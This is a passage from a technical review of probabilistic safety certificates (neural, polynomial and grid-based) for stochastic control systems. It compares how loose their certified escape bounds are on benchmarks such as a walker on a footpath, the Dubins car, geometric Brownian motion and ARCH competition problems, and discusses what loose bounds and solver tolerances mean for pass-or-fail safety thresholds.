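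Badings and colleagues call the logarithm of such a function a logarithmic reach-avoid supermartingale, or logRASM, and train the network to represent it directly. The condition on the next step has to use log E[exp V(x′)], the logarithm of the average, rather than the average of the logarithm, which would be smaller. Both forms prove the same probability, so the logarithm reduces the computation needed for the proof but does not tighten the inequality. In their example with a target of 0.9999, K = 20, τ = 0.001 and a lowest value of 148 in the cell, the ordinary check subtracts a margin of 200 and requires a negative expected value, which a positive function cannot have. The logarithmic check requires an expected value below 145.5.

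The margin still affects how tight a certificate can be. The exact certificate for the sloping path without the bench, (3/7)ˣ, does not fall on average, so it leaves no room for a margin. With cells 0.074 of a stone wide, (½)ˣ is the tightest function of the form rˣ that passes, and its looseness ratio from 20 stones is 22. Cells a tenth as wide would allow r = 0.435 and a ratio of about 1.4.

### Certified targets

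Badings and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons in their experiments. They set a target probability, ran the loop with ten random seeds, and counted a case as a success if at least eight runs finished within 30 minutes. The baseline is their own implementation of the earlier method, without the logarithm or the tighter Lipschitz constants. The table gives the highest target each method met and its average time.

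| System | State variables | Baseline | Logarithm and tighter constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999 (699 s) | 0.999999 (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 0.999999 (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.8 (721 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.8 (252 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 0.9 or above | 0.999999 (454 s) |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 0.9999 (400 s) |

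Both changes mattered. On the harder linear layout, the logarithm alone reached at most 0.99, and the tighter constants alone met no target.

The column of certified probabilities does not measure how safe the systems are or how tight a neural certificate can be. On the first linear system, a target of 0.8 took 47 seconds and a target of 0.999999 took 42. If the two trained policies are about equally safe, the first result gives a failure bound of 0.2 when the true probability is below one in a million. The looseness ratio would be at least 200,000, almost entirely because of the choice of target.

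Calculating the ratio for the higher target requires a reference value, which would take many millions of simulation runs to estimate. The logarithms of the trained functions range from −20 to 75, although 13.8 on the unsafe set would have been enough. Values above 13.8 do not tighten the bound, because the verifier checks the expected decrease only where the logarithm is below that threshold.

Badings and colleagues trained starting policies with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which improve a controller by trial and error. The loop certified most of these policies at 0.999999, but no single pair of values for two training parameters worked on every benchmark. Certification failed on the pendulum for several algorithms with one pair, and on the other systems for some of the longest-trained policies with the other.

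### Neural barrier functions against polynomials

Mathiesen and colleagues train the certificate to make the bound on escape probability as low as possible, with no preset target. Their loss combines violations of the certificate's conditions with the bound itself, η + Hβ. The weight on the bound starts at 1 and falls by 3 per cent after each of 150 rounds of training, to about 0.01. In the last rounds, training therefore aims almost entirely at a valid certificate, which loosens the bound somewhat. The loss also covers a small box around every sampled state. Larger boxes gave flatter functions, with less slack per step but a higher initial value.

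They compared networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons with SOS polynomials on three systems over ten steps. The table converts their safety probabilities to escape probabilities. They give no simulated values, so the last column comes from hand calculations with the equations in their appendix. The printed noise parameters only make sense as standard deviations. If the linear system's 0.1 were a variance, the probability of leaving the safe set in the first step from the worst initial state would be about 0.02, far above both best certified bounds.

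| System | SOS, degree 8 | SOS, degree 13 | SOS, degree 15 | Neural | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 variables | 0.025 | 0.0016 | 0.00024 | 0.00003 | 1.4 to 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Polynomial, 2 variables | 0.767 | 0.319 | failed | 0.0083 | practically 0 |
| Dubins car, 3 variables | failed | failed | failed | 0.130 | 0 |

On the linear system, the neural bound is 50 to 220 times too high, and the best polynomial bound is 400 to 1,700 times too high. Training and checking the network took a few hours, compared with minutes for the polynomial. But the polynomial certificates are tighter than the neural ones for the walker and for the halving system without obstacles.

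The polynomial system has two unsafe regions. The runs that start closest to the first, a disc, move away from it at once. The second begins 1.4 units to the right of the nearest starting point. Runs cover less than half of that distance in ten steps, and the noise is far too small to make up the difference.

The Dubins car is a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers. Noise affects its heading directly, but not its position. The car starts at −0.95 on the horizontal axis and leaves the safe set at −1.9. The first step is straight ahead and does not change the horizontal position. Each of the other nine steps covers 0.1, so the car cannot get past −1.85. The other edges are further away, so the true probability of escape within the horizon is 0, and the certified bound of 0.13 is infinitely loose.

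The escape bound of 0.13 must come from the network, its training or the bounds used to check it, not from the constant slack. The car turns steadily, and after about 15 steps its heading leaves the range that the model covers, where the process stops and the certificate is zero. The car has a negligible probability of reaching any edge of the safe set before then, so a certificate exists with zero slack and an initial value of practically zero. Mathiesen and colleagues present the result as a certified safety of 87 per cent on a system for which the polynomial search found nothing useful. That comparison is correct, but the system is a poor test of tightness.

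### Checking during training

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) puts the verifier's bounds into the loss. It covers stochastic differential equations, the continuous-time counterpart of the systems above, so the expected change per step becomes an expected rate of change, which depends on the network's first and second derivatives. For every cell of the state space, the loss contains an upper bound on the violation anywhere in that cell. A loss of exactly zero therefore proves the certificate valid without a separate check. The method periodically splits the worst cells and merges neighbouring ones that pass by a wide margin.

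The required reach-avoid probability is 0.95 throughout, and training stops when the method reaches it. In one experiment, the method trained a controller and a certificate together on four systems with two or three state variables, including a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft. The run on the aircraft model took nearly 23 hours. Monte Carlo simulation gave a success probability of 1.0 for all four systems. The certified failure bound is 0.05, so if there were at least a thousand runs per system, the looseness ratio is at least 17.

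Their second method drops the cells. It samples up to a million states, trains the network in the ordinary way, and then uses a linear programme to adjust only the last layer's weights so that the conditions hold at every sample and λ is as large as possible. Without this adjustment, at least one sample violated a condition in every case study. On geometric Brownian motion, a two-variable system whose noise grows with the state, the second method gave 0.999991 where the first had stopped at 0.95. If the sampled certificate is valid everywhere, the first method's failure bound of 0.05 is at least 5,500 times too high. For an inverted pendulum, the second method gave 0.997, which under the same condition would make the first method's bound at least 17 times too high.

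But the sampled certificate may not be valid everywhere. The theorem guarantees, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions hold except on a region whose share of the sampling distribution is at most a small number, such as 0.00013. In the largest system, which has ten state variables, the excepted region can still be wide. If the samples are uniform, a ten-dimensional cube with that share of the volume has sides 41 per cent as long as those of the domain. The system might spend much of its time in such a region, and Kong and colleagues say that the probability bound follows only if the conditions hold there too. The 0.999994 they report for ten variables is therefore not a certified bound in the sense of the other results.

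### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already trains a function with some of the properties a certificate needs. This value function gives the expected future reward from each state, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a value function v that is 1 on the target, 0 on the unsafe set and γE[v(x′)] elsewhere, where x′ is the next state. If T is the time a run takes to reach the target, v is the average of γᵀ over all runs, with failed runs counting as zero. Since γᵀ is at most 1, v is never above the reach-avoid probability.

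The discount makes this bound loose regardless of the danger. On the sloping path, the walker takes 25 steps on average to get from 20 stones to the bench. With γ = 0.99, v is 0.78 at the start, so the bound on the probability of failure is 0.22. The true probability is 4.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound is about 5 million times too high. To reduce the loss from discounting to one in a million, γ would have to be within about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of 1. The standard way to compute v, repeated substitution into its own equation, would then converge extremely slowly, because each round reduces the error by a factor of only γ.

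Pan and colleagues point out the same weakness for tasks that take many steps and correct for it by dividing by the average discount on successful runs. The corrected value is an estimate and no longer a proven lower bound. It can still help train their policy, but a certificate would need a separate check, as would any value function that a network only approximates.

Discounting does no harm when the claim is that something happens with probability one. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 at every step spent in a desired set of states. Until the system reaches that set, the value V rises on average because the reward gets closer. So 1/(1 − γ) − V, which is never negative, falls on average. They prove that it certifies a wide class of long-run properties if the policy satisfies the property with probability one and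 reaches the desired states within a bounded expected time. They tested this on a small finite grid world, where they solved for the value function directly and confirmed the probabilities with the model checker PRISM. The theorem covers only properties that hold with probability one, so there is no looseness ratio to compute.

### Systems beyond grids and polynomials

The published system dimensions only partly support the argument that a loose bound is better than none and that neural certificates handle dynamics which grids and SOS polynomials cannot. Badings and colleagues certified a probability of 0.9999 for a system with four state variables, but only half of their ten runs finished within 90 minutes. Mathiesen and colleagues stopped at three variables. Kong and colleagues reached five with a full proof, but training took almost 32 hours and 342,000 cells, compared with 14 seconds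 and 607 cells for the same type of system with two variables. An earlier neural method that they ran for comparison ran out of memory at three variables.

Grid and polynomial methods have handled higher-dimensional systems than neural certificates have. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti's interval model covered a linear system with seven variables, SOS polynomials have certified a quadrotor with six, and piecewise-constant certificates have certified one with eight. Neural methods replace the stored constants with a network, but they still face exponential growth with dimension because their verifiers also divide the state space into cells.

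The older methods can still be used when the dynamics contain a neural network. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) consider systems whose dynamics are a trained network. They enclose the network piece by piece between linear functions, as SOS searches do with other non-polynomial dynamics, and report that this works for networks with several layers and hundreds of neurons per layer. However, Mathiesen and colleagues encoded the Dubins car in a similar way for their SOS comparison and got no useful result.

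The case for neural methods is stronger on two other grounds. For systems with two or three variables and bounded noise, they certify failure probabilities as low as one in a million over an unlimited time horizon. By comparison, the interval models and piecewise-constant certificates for six or more variables gave bounds between about 0.05 and 0.44 over ten steps. A learner can also adjust a neural controller based on where the proof fails, so that the verifier can handle the finished controller.

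## Measured gaps on other benchmark systems

Most of the looseness ratios so far come from systems that the developers of certificate methods chose for their own papers. Shared benchmarks would be a fairer test, because other people's tools compute the same probabilities, but few certificates have been tested on them. Many published comparisons also lack a reference value, though one can be calculated by hand where the equations are simple enough. The reference values and ratios in this section come from such calculations unless the text names a source.

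### The ARCH competition

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems runs a friendly competition in which developers apply their tools to common problems. *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes the first edition for stochastic models. Participants applied certificates to one of its five benchmarks, a driverless lawn mower with six state variables. The mower heads for a distant point at 2 metres per second, and the unsafe set is an obstacle near the starting area. A polynomial certificate of degree 2 gave a safety probability of at least 0.8852 over 200 steps, so the escape probability is at most 0.1148.

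The competition produced no reference value for the mower. FAUST², a tool that divides the state space into cells, could not handle it because the noise acts on only two of the six variables, and the tool's calculations for such systems require affine dynamics. The certificate succeeded on the mower, whereas the grid method failed because of the form of the equations, not because it ran out of memory.

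A rough check casts doubt on the result. The mower can start as close as 1.5 metres to the obstacle, facing in any direction, and needs at least 0.75 seconds to reach it. The competition report does not give the length of a time step. If the 200 steps last less than 0.75 seconds in total, no run can reach the obstacle, so the true escape probability is zero and the bound of 0.1148 is infinitely loose. If they last more than about 0.8 seconds, a mower that starts 1.5 metres away and faces the obstacle hits it before the controller can turn it away. The escape probability from the worst start is then close to 1, unless the noise is very large, and the bound is false.

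### A rare event with an exact answer

*ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2021) lists no tools for the 2021 edition that build certificates. One of its benchmarks, geometric Brownian motion, is still useful because it has an exact solution for events as rare as one in ten billion. In this standard model for prices, a quantity X starts at 1, and its logarithm rises by an average of 1 per second, with normally distributed fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 1 after one second. The task is to find the probability that X reaches a given level L within one second.

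The third column below gives the upper bounds from AMYTISS, a tool that builds a finite model and adds a bound on its error. The last two columns give hand calculations for two kinds of certificate.

| Level L | Exact probability | AMYTISS | Exponential certificate | Lower limit on any bound with constant slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.27 | 0.1 | 0.1401 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 69.09 | 0.001 | 0.0080 | 0.0053 | 0.26 |
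| 217.5 | 0.00001 | 0.0253 | 0.000068 | 0.20 |
| 1,717.25 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2010 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 |

The looseness ratio of the AMYTISS bound grows from 1.4 to about two billion, though the comparison with the continuous formula is not exact because AMYTISS uses a discrete-time version of the model. From the third level on, the bound rises as the event becomes rarer, probably because a higher level means a larger region to cover and hence a larger error term. X cannot reach 1,717 without passing 69, so the bound of 0.0080 for level 69 also holds for every higher level. With that bound, the ratio is still 80 million.

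The exponential certificate, the same kind that gave a ratio of 5.3 for the walker on the footpath, multiplies a power of X/L by a factor that shrinks with time, so that the product's expected value stays constant. With the best power, the bound is exp(−(ln L − 1)²/2). Its ratio is 3.2 at the first level and only 9.3 at the last, although the event there is a billion times rarer.

Every certificate with constant slack must give a bound of at least 0.14 for this event, whose probability is 10⁻¹⁰. As with the walker who may go home early, the bound must also cover a process that someone may stop at any time, provided that it runs for one second on average. Suppose someone stops it as soon as X has fallen about 7 per cent below its starting value. In about 14 per cent of runs, X never falls that far and grows to 1,717 in roughly seven seconds. The other runs stop early enough to bring the average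 down to one second.

Simulation is also unreliable for very rare events. Abate and colleagues report that 10,000 ordinary runs produced no hits beyond the fourth level. They also tried splitting, which simulates 1,000 particles, copies those that reach each level, and multiplies the fractions that get through. For the highest level, the average over 1,000 repetitions was 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 28 per cent too low. Part of the shortfall probably arises because X can cross a level and return between two time steps of the simulation. A single repetition had a typical error of 301 per cent, and a quarter of the repetitions gave an estimate of zero.

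A proven bound on a rare event can be tight. Another 2021 benchmark concerns the probability that a storage basin at a sewage plant overflows in heavy rain. The tool ProbReach gave guaranteed upper bounds of 0.00121 for a basin of 30 million litres and 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ for one of 42 million. Ordinary simulation gave 0.00114 and 9.45 × 10⁻⁷, so the ratios are close to 1 for both basins. The second ratio is slightly below 1, which is within the simulation's error. The only random quantity in the model is the duration of the rain, so no uncertainty accumulates from step to step, and ProbReach can search the range of durations for those that cause an overflow.

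### Reference values that disagree

In the heated tank benchmark, the reference value depends strongly on the simulator and its time step. The tank has two pumps and a valve, all of which can fail, and the simulators estimate the probability that it runs dry within 1,000 hours. FIGARO, a toolset developed mostly by the French electricity company EDF, estimated 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ with half-hour time steps and 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ with six-minute steps. Two simulators that calculate the moment of each switch or failure gave 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. A certified bound of 0.001 on this system would have a looseness ratio of 11 against the highest estimate and 50 against the lowest.

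On other benchmarks, bounds can only be compared with other bounds. In 2018, the tool FAUST² certified that a suitable controller keeps the temperature in a seven-variable model of a heated building within limits for six steps with a probability of at least 0.79. The tool calculated a safety probability of 1 on a simplified model with one variable, then subtracted 0.15 for the error of its grid and 0.06 for the simplification, so the whole failure bound of 0.21 is an allowance for error. In 2021, the tool SysCore certified 0.9035 for the same benchmark. The best achievable failure probability is therefore at most 0.0965, and the earlier bound was at least about 2.2 times too high. Nobody has established how loose the newer bound is.

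The competition reports also list the highest safety probability each tool found anywhere in the initial region, so these figures are for the best starting state instead of the worst. A certificate that covers the whole initial region would look far too loose next to them, even if it were exact.

Results reported under the same benchmark name may describe different systems. The 2018 specification of an anaesthesia benchmark sets the variance of the noise to 0.001, but the discussion of the FAUST² results gives it as 5. The results fit neither value. With a variance of 0.001, a patient who starts in the middle of the safe range is almost certain to stay there for five steps, but FAUST² reported a highest safety probability of 0.56, with an error of at most 0.23. With a variance of 5, the probability of staying safe for even one step is at most about 0.7, but FAUST² reported 1, with an error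 of at most 0.16.

### Reaching a target with a required probability

Cao and colleagues tested their conditions for infinite-horizon reach-avoid problems on four systems with two state variables. They fixed a required probability p, then recorded whether a solver found a valid certificate. They searched for polynomial certificates with a semidefinite programme, and for neural ones by alternating between training and checking for at most ten rounds. They compared the conditions with one another and gave no exact or simulated probabilities, but the published equations are simple enough to compute or simulate some.

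The first system starts inside a disc of radius 1, about 0.18 above its lower edge, and has to reach a smaller disc further up. Each step moves it upwards by about 0.014 on average, with uniform noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. Approximating it as a random walk with steady drift gives a probability of about 0.16 that it crosses the lower edge. Polynomials of degree 8, 10 and 16 certified reach-avoid probabilities of at least 0.15, 0.50 and 0.65, so the upper bound on the failure probability fell from 0.85 to 0.35. The last bound is roughly twice the random-walk estimate.

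The second system is a predator–prey model with a random growth rate. Its calculated probability of leaving the safe set within the first two steps is 0.006. The certified failure bound at degree 12 was 0.10, so it is at most 17 times too high.

In the third system, each step multiplies both variables by roughly 0.6 and adds a little bounded noise. The system reaches the target within two steps from every allowed starting state, for any values of the noise. The true failure probability is exactly zero, and the certified bound is 0.2.

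The fourth system has a sine term, so Cao and colleagues could use only neural certificates. Its controller damps the motion so strongly that the bounded noise can never keep the state out of the target. The failure probability is again zero, but the certified bound is 0.4.

These bounds reflect the values of p that Cao and colleagues chose to test, just as the neural certificate bounds reflect preset targets. For the two systems that cannot fail, the looseness ratio is infinite for any p below 1.

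On the third system, networks with four neurons per layer met p = 0.8 under three of the seven conditions, and networks with eight neurons met it under six. Neither size met the seventh condition, the older one that also requires safety for all time, even at p = 0.6. The polynomial search found a degree-4 certificate for that condition at p = 0.8 in less than a second, so the networks' failure there must come from the training or the checking, not from the inequality. On the first two systems, the neural method found no certificate, while the polynomial search found one in at most about 18 seconds.

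Cao and colleagues' tables give a discount factor of 0.0009 for one condition on the second and third systems, which must be a misprint. That condition multiplies the certified probability by the discount factor at every step before the target, so it could not certify a probability above 0.0009. For the first system they used 0.9999, which lowers the certified probability by less than 1 per cent over the roughly 90 steps of a typical run.

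### Programs and models with unknown parameters

Supermartingale certificates are also used to analyse probabilistic programs, which draw random numbers as they run. Here an escape is the failure of an assertion, which is a statement in the code that should always be true. For programs with finitely many states, a model checker can compute the exact escape probability as a reference value.

A program sends 100 messages, each of which fails with probability 0.1, and asserts that five failures never occur in a row. The state is the current number of consecutive failures, from 0 to 5. A run of five failures can begin at the first message, with probability 0.00001, or directly after a success at any of 95 later positions, with probability 0.000009 each. These probabilities sum to 0.000865, which is very slightly more than the escape probability because outcomes with more than one such run are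 counted more than once.

A certificate with constant slack β can be worked out by hand. Let B(n) be its value after n consecutive failures, with a value of 0 after a success. From zero failures, the next value is B(1) with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so setting 0.1 × B(1) equal to β gives B(1) = 10β. From one failure, setting 0.1 × B(2) equal to B(1) + β gives B(2) = 110β. Continuing in this way gives B(5) = 111,110β, which must equal 1. The slack is therefore 0.000009 per message, the bound for 100 messages is 0.00090, and the looseness ratio is 1.04.

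The constant slack that loosens the walker's bound by a factor of 11 barely loosens the bound here. The program returns to its starting state after every success, so risk accumulates at the same rate throughout the run, and a constant amount per step approximates it closely. The ratio of the bound to the exact probability also hardly changes as the failure event becomes rarer. For ten failures in a row, the exact probability is 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ and the bound is 9.0 × 10⁻⁹, a ratio of 1.10.

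Some models have transition probabilities that depend on unknown parameters, such as a failure rate known only to lie within a range. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) adds the parameters to the state as extra variables that never change. An ordinary certificate for the enlarged system is a function of both state and parameters, and it proves a bound for every parameter value at once. Their program uses a constraint solver to search for polynomial certificates. If it finds none for a box of parameter values, it cuts the box in two and tries again.

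Mallik and Žikelić tested this on random walks that start between 2 and 3. For each box of parameters, the program tries to prove either that some controller brings the walk to 90 with a probability of at least 0.9, or that every controller leaves it below 90 with a probability of at least 0.1. Near the border between the two cases, neither proof succeeds and the boxes stay undecided. In the variant that the solver Z3 handled best, the undecided share of the parameter range fell to 12.5 per cent in 83 seconds. In another variant, neither of the two solvers reached 12.5 per cent within 15 minutes. Mallik and Žikelić stopped each attempt after 25 seconds, so a box may be undecided because the computation was slow or because the bound was loose.

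One of the certificates printed by Mallik and Žikelić proves a tighter bound than they claim. The certificate is linear in the position and one parameter, is at most 0.283 at the start, and must exceed 1.11 at position 90. By Ville's inequality, the walk reaches 90 with probability at most 0.283/1.11, or 0.255. The stated result needs only a bound of 0.9, because the program checked only whether that threshold could be proved. Calculating looseness from the threshold would therefore overstate the certificate's looseness by a factor of 3.5. Mallik and Žikelić report thresholds and running times for these walks but no exact or simulated probability, so the looseness ratio can't be calculated for either bound.

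### The systems side by side

The table collects these results and the main ones from earlier sections, ordered by reference value. For reach-avoid problems, the bound and the reference are both failure probabilities. An empty cell means no value is available.

| System | State variables | Horizon | Certified bound | Reference value | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map with shrinking noise | 1 | infinite | 0.656 (polynomial) | 0.2321 (exhaustive calculation) | 2.8 |
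| Three heated rooms, reach-avoid | 3 | 10 steps | 0.26 (one polynomial per step) | 0.18 (simulation) | 1.4 |
| Drift inside a disc, reach-avoid | 2 | infinite | 0.35 (polynomial) | about 0.16 (by hand) | about 2 |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 10 steps | 0.44 (piecewise-constant) | 0.05 (simulation) | 9 |
| Walker on the footpath | 1 | 10 steps | 0.1614 (polynomial) | 0.0116 (published true value) | 14 |
| Predator–prey model, reach-avoid | 2 | infinite | 0.10 (polynomial) | at least 0.006 (by hand) | at most 17 |
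| Brownian motion, level 69 | 1 | 1 second | 0.0053 (exponential) | 0.001 (formula) | 5.3 |
| Five failed messages in a row | 1 | 100 steps | 0.00090 (by hand) | 0.00086 (by hand) | 1.04 |
| Halving system | 2 | 10 steps | 0.001 (piecewise-constant) | 0.0002 (by hand) | 5 |
| Linear system | 2 | 10 steps | 0.00003 (neural) | 1.4 to 6 × 10⁻⁷ (by hand) | 50 to 220 |
| Brownian motion, level 1,717 | 1 | 1 second | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ (exponential) | 10⁻¹⁰ (formula) | 9.3 |
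| Same, constant slack | 1 | 1 second | at least 0.14 (any function) | 10⁻¹⁰ (formula) | at least 1.4 billion |
| Shrinking linear map, reach-avoid | 2 | infinite | 0.2 (polynomial and neural) | 0 (by hand) | infinite |
| Damped system with sine term, reach-avoid | 2 | infinite | 0.4 (neural) | 0 (by hand) | infinite |
| Dubins car | 3 | 10 steps | 0.130 (neural) | 0 (by hand) | infinite |
| Lawn mower | 6 | 200 steps | 0.1148 (polynomial) | | |
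| Parametric random walk | 1, plus parameters | infinite | 0.255 (polynomial) | | |

The ratio depends on how an escape happens, not only on how rare it is. The failed messages and the Brownian motion at level 69 have similar escape probabilities, but a constant slack loosens the bound by a factor of 1.04 for the first and at least 260 for the second. The Brownian motion escapes only after an unusually long push in one direction, through states that it almost never visits but that the slack has to cover. The less noise such a system has, the longer the push must be, which is why halving the walker's noise loosened her bound so much.

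The effect of the horizon also differs between the two systems. The walker's bound tightens as the horizon grows. For a single step from 25 centimetres off centre, the escape probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the certificate x² gives a bound of 0.0725. The ratio of the bound to the true probability falls to 14 after ten steps and about 2 after forty, because by then an escape is no longer rare. The message program's bound slowly loosens, with a ratio of 1.04 for 100 messages and 1.5 for 100,000. At 100,000 messages the bound is 0.90 and the true probability is 0.59, because the bound keeps growing linearly while the probability levels off.

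The ratios in the table show no trend with dimension. Only one system with more than three state variables has a ratio, and its escape probability of 0.05 is not rare, so none of these sources gives a ratio for a rare event in a high-dimensional system. The published results are also selective, since the 2018 competition report includes results only where a tool could compute a solution. The ratio is easy to calculate when a certificate search returns a bound of 1, but such results are seldom published.

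Certificates are most useful in high dimensions, where grids become too large. For the anaesthesia benchmark, with three state variables, FAUST² needed 76,832 cells for one time step and 104 million for five. The 2021 tool StocHy took 5 seconds on a chain of two variables and almost an hour on a chain of three. However, AMYTISS can save memory by recalculating transition probabilities as needed instead of storing the table. It solved a parking problem this way for a car model with seven state variables in under 14 minutes.

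For rare events that grids cannot handle, the reference value would have to come from a method such as splitting. Its 28 per cent error on the Brownian motion matters little when the ratio of the bound to the reference value could be ten or a million. Splitting could provide the missing reference value for the lawn mower, once someone has settled the length of a time step.

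## What a loose bound does to a pass-or-fail threshold

Whoever approves a system usually sets a threshold, the highest acceptable escape probability over a stated horizon. The simplest rule is to pass the system if its certified bound, η + Hβ, is at or below the threshold and fail it otherwise. A valid bound is never below the escape probability, so under the model this rule never passes a system that exceeds the threshold. It can fail a system that meets the threshold, and a looser bound makes that more likely.

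### The walker at 5 per cent

Suppose the threshold for the walker on the flat footpath is an escape probability of 0.05 over ten steps. Her actual probability is 0.0116, but she fails under every certificate in the comparison by Laurenti and Lahijanian, because even the tightest gives a bound of 0.1614. She passes with an interval chain of 2-centimetre cells, which gives a bound of 0.025, but fails with 10-centimetre cells.

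A better function would not change the result, because no certificate with a constant slack can give a bound much below 0.13 for this walker. Even the exponential certificate that changes with time gives 0.0615, which narrowly misses the threshold.

The rule in effect applies a much stricter threshold than the stated one. The quadratic that ignores small deviations gives a bound of 0.05 or less only if σ, the standard deviation of a step, is at most 5.4 centimetres. At that limit, the walker's escape probability is about one in 100,000. An exact calculation would pass her with σ up to about 13 centimetres.

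A system that fails this rule may still be under the threshold. Rejecting it as too risky requires a proven lower limit on its escape probability that is above the threshold. The walker's lower limit is 0.89 per cent, so the certificate and the lower limit together leave her case undecided at a threshold of 5 per cent. At a threshold of 0.5 per cent, the lower limit would prove that she is too risky.

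### Three tempting repairs

An engineer who knows that the walker is safe might raise the threshold, correct the bound, or drop the threshold and compare designs instead. The table shows the results of the first two options for three systems, assuming the true limit is still 5 per cent.

| System | Escape probability | Certified bound | Bound divided by 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat path, steps of 10 cm | 0.0116 | 0.161 | 0.012 |
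| Flat path, steps of 5 cm | 1 to 2 in a million | 0.043 | 0.003 |
| Sloping path | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.014 |

The third system is a variant of the sloping path. The walker starts one stone from the ditch, and each step goes towards it with probability 0.16 and away from it with probability 0.84. Her chance of ever falling in is 0.16/0.84, or about 0.190, and the best zero-slack certificate gives a bound of exactly that value.

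A threshold of 20 per cent passes the first walker, as intended. It also passes the walker on the sloping path, whose probability of ending in the ditch is 16 times as high and nearly four times the true limit. Raising the threshold makes up for looseness only in systems whose bounds are loose, and you can't tell from the threshold alone which systems those are.

The best polynomial bound for the first walker is 14 times the true probability. Dividing every bound by 14 gives the right answer for that walker, but it also passes the dangerous walker, whose corrected figure is 0.014. For the walker with smaller steps, the corrected figure is still over a thousand times too high. There is no typical ratio, because the ratio depends on the system and usually grows as escapes become rarer. Even dividing by a good average would turn a proven bound into an estimate, since the result can fall below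 the true probability.

Dividing a bound by an estimate of how loose it is gives a valid bound only if the original is proven to be at least that loose. But proving that a bound of 0.16 is at least 14 times too high means proving that the escape probability is at most 0.16/14. That proof already gives the tighter bound, so the division is unnecessary.

The third repair is to choose the design with the lowest bound, but this can select the more dangerous design. Suppose a gardener can lay either the flat path, with a certified bound of 0.161, or the original sloping path, where each step goes towards the ditch with probability 0.3. On the sloping path the walker starts three stones from the ditch, so the bound is (3/7)³, or 0.079. A gardener who compares bounds chooses the sloping path. Its bound is exact, so the walker falls in with probability 0.079, nearly seven times the 0.0116 of the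 flat path. Even the best possible certificate with a constant slack gives about 0.13 for the flat path, so the ranking would stay the same.

The ranking is reliable among flat paths that differ only in how unsteady the walker is, because the bound and the escape probability then rise together, but it is unreliable between systems of different kinds. Software that adjusts a controller to minimise η + Hβ makes this comparison repeatedly, and Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the resulting controller is generally not the safest, with zero slack as an exception.

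A reliable comparison uses both lower and upper bounds. The flat path's escape probability lies between 0.0089 and 0.161, a range that includes 0.079, so the certificate does not show which path is safer. With the fine interval chain, the upper bound falls to 0.025, which proves that the flat path is safer.

### One in a thousand per year

Thresholds for real machines usually cover much longer periods than ten steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes about 316 million steps in a year. If the limit is an escape probability of one in a thousand per year, the slack per step can be at most 0.001 divided by 316 million, or about 3 × 10⁻¹², even if the initial value η is zero.

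That is far smaller than the error allowed by the solvers that search for polynomial certificates. MOSEK's *Parameters (alphabetical list sorted by type)*, part of the manual for the solver that *StochasticBarrier.jl* and its rivals used, lists a default tolerance of 10⁻⁸ for semidefinite problems, over 3,000 times the available slack. A hidden error of 10⁻⁸ per step would use up the year's allowance of 0.001 in 100,000 steps, or less than three hours. If the solver cannot reach its tolerance, it accepts a solution within 1,000 times that tolerance and still labels it optimal. An error of that size would use up the allowance in ten seconds.

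Tightening the solver's tolerance rarely helps. According to MOSEK's manual page *Conic Optimization*, the defaults are already close to the best accuracy achievable on most problems. Multiplying the whole certificate by a million does not help either, because the solver measures its errors relative to the largest constant in the constraints, which grows by the same factor.

*In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) describes the effect of solver inaccuracy as solving a slightly different problem, in which the equations hold only to within the tolerance. The resulting certificate may be false. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) shows a false certificate for a system without noise and finds that errors grow with the size of the matrices and the degree of the polynomials. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) gives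 the same warning for bounds on failure probability.

Adding the error to the slack makes such a result valid. For a degree-16 polynomial on the footpath, the fourth condition has 17 coefficients, and no power of x exceeds 1 on the path. If each coefficient is wrong by at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, the slack is wrong by at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. Over ten steps this adds about three in a million to a bound of 0.16, which is harmless. Over a year at ten steps a second it adds more than 100, which makes the bound useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

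Exact arithmetic avoids that correction. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) rounds the solver's output to fractions and checks the result symbolically, because exact and high-precision solvers were too slow for its problems. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) describes another technique, which pads the problem so that the solution has a margin that can absorb the rounding error.

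The margin can loosen the bound substantially when the slack has to be tiny. Suppose the padding forces the fourth condition to hold with at least ε to spare at every safe state. The expected score then rises by at most β − ε per step, and the same induction as before shows that the bound exceeds the escape probability by at least ε times the expected number of steps the system remains safe. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and 316 million steps, a system that nearly always stays safe gets a bound of about 3 or more. Rounding and checking without a margin avoids this extra looseness, but the check may then fail.

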